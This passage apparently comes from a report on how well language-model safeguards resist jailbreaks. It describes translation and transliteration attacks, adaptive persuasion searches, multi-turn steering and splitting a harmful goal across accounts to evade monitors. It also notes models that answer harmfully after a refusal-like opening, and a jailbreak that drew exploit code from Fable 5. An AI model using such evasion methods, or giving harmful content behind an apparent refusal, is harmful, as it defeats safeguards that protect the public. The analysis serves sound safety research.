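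Safety from filters should also resist persuasion fairly well, since the classifier is separate from the model that the attacker persuades. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals does not disable the separate safeguards, SecurityWeek reported. Filters are weaker against new forms of attack, especially ones that the model understands and the filter does not.

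Safety from understanding should resist attacks that put a harmful request in a new form, because the refusal depends on the request's meaning, which stays the same. But the model has to understand the new form well enough to recognise the harm. Persuasion is harder to resist, because a model that takes context into account can also be misled by false context.

A split goal can defeat both filters and understanding if they judge one exchange at a time.

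### The same requests in other languages and scripts

The July 2026 benchmark in *Minionese* tests new forms. It starts from 385 harmful requests in English, each paired with a harmless request of similar structure and length. The researchers put every pair into 18 languages, which they sorted into four tiers by how much training text exists, and used four kinds of change:

- **Plain translation** puts the whole request into the other language.
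- **Mixed language** translates only the words that make the request harmful.
- **Transliteration** writes the translation in a different script, such as Korean in Latin letters.
- **Round-trip translation** goes into the language, back to English and into the language again, which leaves slightly unnatural phrasing.

The tests covered three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no filters. A judge model read the answers, translated into English where necessary, and counted any coherent answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack.

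With plain translation, Llama 3.1 refused about 92% of harmful requests in the top tier of languages, which includes English, Chinese and French. It refused 3% in Zulu, 2% in Scottish Gaelic and none in Yoruba. Qwen2.5 refused 25% in Yoruba and 4% in Swahili, and Aya Expanse refused 5% in Swahili. Average refusal rates in the bottom tier were about 20% for Llama, 45% for Qwen and 65% for Aya.

Changing the script reduced refusals most in languages that the models otherwise handled well. Aya refused 86% of requests in ordinary Korean, 49% after a round trip and 2% in Latin letters. For Llama in Hindi, the figures were 85%, 52% and 1%. Mixing languages also reduced refusals in every tier, but not as far.

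Some of the transliteration results are hard to believe. Qwen refused 25% of the Yoruba requests before transliteration and all of them after, but Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so the conversion should have changed little. The researchers attribute the pattern to the script, but a fault in preparing or scoring the text could also explain it.

To test whether the models had lost comprehension or only refusal, the researchers trained probes on the activations for plain translations. In the top three tiers, a probe given one harmful and one harmless request ranked the harmful one higher at least 85% of the time. This was true even in languages where the models seldom refused, so the models there seem mostly to have lost refusal, not comprehension. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the later layers, which suggests the models no longer recognised the harm. In the earlier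 formula for willingness, A = 1 − R × L, the link L fails first, and R fails too in the rarest languages.

These probes, too, may have learned to detect particular words rather than harm, because the paired requests differ only in the words that make one of them harmful.

The benchmark is also weak evidence of how much harm the answers could do. The coherence check covered only an answer's language, length and characters. Nawal and colleagues found that small models often can't understand requests in languages with little text on the web, so many of Llama's answers in Yoruba may have been useless to an attacker.

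### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

A test built from known attacks tends to overstate a system's safety. Developers can train on published attacks, so a good score may show only that the system resists those. The test also doesn't change its attacks after a refusal, as a person would.

Feedback can make an attacker's search much shorter. Suppose an attack works only if three details are right, and each guess at a detail has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. An attacker who must guess all three at once needs 20³ = 8,000 attempts on average. If the system's replies reveal when a single detail is right, the attacker can find them one at a time, in about 3 × 20 = 60 attempts.

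Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to classifier scores so that they could refine their attacks. The company found that this kind of sustained testing uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on three Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks put each request into one of six templates, such as a code or a standard role play. In the persuasion attack, another model rewrote the request once without seeing any reply. In the adaptive search, that model wrote several versions, kept the promising ones and revised them based on the replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models judged the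 answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewrite, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

A developer who tested only the templates would conclude that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost impossible to jailbreak. Comparing the templates with the search is a little unfair, because each use of a template counts as a separate attempt, while a whole search counts as one. But even if every template success involved a different request, the six templates together would have worked on only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. The search succeeded far more often, though it probably also had more tries.

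Against both Fable models, about half of the search's successes came at its first step, so writing a fresh disguise for each request may matter as much as revising it afterwards.

The last two rows of the table leave out attempts that got an empty reply, which were 44% of the search and persuasion attempts for Fable 5, 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. With those attempts excluded, Fable 5 resists the search barely better than Opus 4.8. Franco did not establish what produced the empty replies. Classifiers are a likely cause, because they can stop an exchange before the model outputs anything. Also, attacks on cybersecurity, which Fable's classifiers cover, almost never succeeded against either Fable model.

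Persuasion attacks still succeed at different rates across the models when only answered attempts count. Fable 5.1 looks much worse than its predecessor, but Franco attacked it with a newer model, which may have been better at persuasion. Fable 5.1's weakest subject was psychological manipulation, where the search and persuasion attacks together succeeded 45.6% of the time. In a small sample that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content.

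### Cisco's tests over several turns

An attacker can also gradually lead a conversation towards harm. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (The Next Web, July 2026) cited the Wall Street Journal in reporting that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article put attack success rates between 8% and 88% across 15 models.

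That range matches the overall results that Conley and Chang (2026) had published for Cisco in May in *Proprietary Problems*, which covered many kinds of harm, so it is not specific to biological weapons. Their discussion gives no separate rate for biological weapons, and most kinds of harm had only about five multi-turn attacks per model, too few for a reliable rate.

Conley and Chang counted an attack as successful if Cisco's testing system recorded that the attacker reached the goal. They did not recheck those records, and they warn against reading the results as true rates of harm. They tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces and did not set out to test finished products, which can have their own instructions and content filters. Filters that a company applies to all its traffic may still have acted, so the results can't show which layer failed.

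| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A low score on single prompts doesn't guarantee a low score in conversation. But the gap between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. Nova 2 Lite and Amazon's two other models did much better over several turns. Extra turns should not make a model less likely to answer the same request, so the two tests probably differed in difficulty.

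The Grok results are a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Reasoning may help a model detect where a conversation is heading, but the test doesn't show why the rate fell.

### A harmful goal in harmless parts

When an attacker steers a single conversation, a model or classifier that reads all of it may still connect the attacker's questions. It can't do this if the attacker asks each question in a separate conversation, because each conversation contains only one question.

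Better judgement would not solve this, because each part of the split goal is harmless by itself. A model that perfectly met both conditions for safety from understanding would still answer every part, and a perfect exchange classifier would let every part through.

To detect a split goal, some part of the system has to look across exchanges. Suppose a harmful plan requires answers to five specialised questions, each asked by one user in 50. If people asked them independently, only one user in 50⁵, or about 312 million, would ask all five, so the combination would be a strong warning even though each question is ordinary. But real interests cluster, and a microbiology student might well ask all five. A monitor would have to identify which combinations are unusual for legitimate work, and might need information about who the user is.

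Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include access controls and offline monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse after the event. Both are separate from the answering model, so they belong with safety from filters. Offline monitoring can't take back an answer the model has already given. According to The Next Web, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and experts judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts after users had received the answers.

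Attackers can also spread their questions over several accounts or companies, or put some of them to an open-weight model on their own computer. No single company would then see the whole pattern. Of the three kinds of safety, only inability doesn't depend on seeing that pattern. If a model lacks the knowledge for one essential part, the attacker has to find that part elsewhere.

### Testing Fable 5's safeguards

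Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the cyber safeguards. Anthropic concluded from all the internal and external tests that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

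Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

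The bug bounty and the Amazon report are consistent, because a system can resist universal jailbreaks and still have narrow weaknesses. Anthropic regards the weakness in the Amazon report as minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. The jailbreak got past the filter but did not give access to an ability that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can test the other models themselves.

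Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks follows the same logic. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other factors. A serious jailbreak can therefore become a minor one without being fixed, once public tools can do the same thing.

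### How quickly developers can repair each safeguard

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the Amazon method and announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, 18 days after the export controls. The classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless programming work. The 99% figure comes from one known attack, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a variation.

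A model's refusals usually take longer to repair, because the developer has to retrain the model and test it again. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It mostly dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the Claude.ai app gives the model, and left fixing the model itself to future releases. A new system prompt is quick to write, but it protects only the users of that app.

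Retraining can also improve one behaviour while another gets worse. In Franco's tests, the adaptive search succeeded on 10.2% of child-safety requests to Fable 5 and 5.5% of those to Fable 5.1, although the newer model was easier to persuade overall. The size of these differences is uncertain because the attacking model also changed, but a stronger attacker would not explain the improvement on child-safety requests.

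Developers cannot repair weights they have already released. They can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep the old copy, and any jailbreak that works on it will go on working.

### The arithmetic of layers

Developers combine several safeguards because every safeguard misses something. Suppose a filter and a model's refusals each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests get past both. The second layer adds nothing if it misses exactly the same requests as the first, because 10% still get through.

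Most cases probably lie in between. If each layer misses a share m of requests, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If each layer misses 10% of attacks (m = 0.1) and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both. The second layer then roughly halves the harm that gets through, whereas independent errors would have cut that harm to a tenth.

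There are good reasons to expect a filter's failures to correlate somewhat with failures of the model's own refusals. Both may work poorly in a language with little training text. Developers may train both on the same known attacks, and a probe may miss harm that the model itself hasn't detected. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes, but both are filters, so this result doesn't show how often a filter and a model's refusals fail together.

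A developer can measure the correlation between the two layers' failures with a filter in the "annotate only" setting described earlier. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the filter misses 100, the model complies with 100, and 40 are in both groups. Both layers fail on 4% of the requests, and the correlation is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33. A measurement on a fixed set of requests may still be too optimistic, because an attacker who adapts will look for requests that both layers miss.
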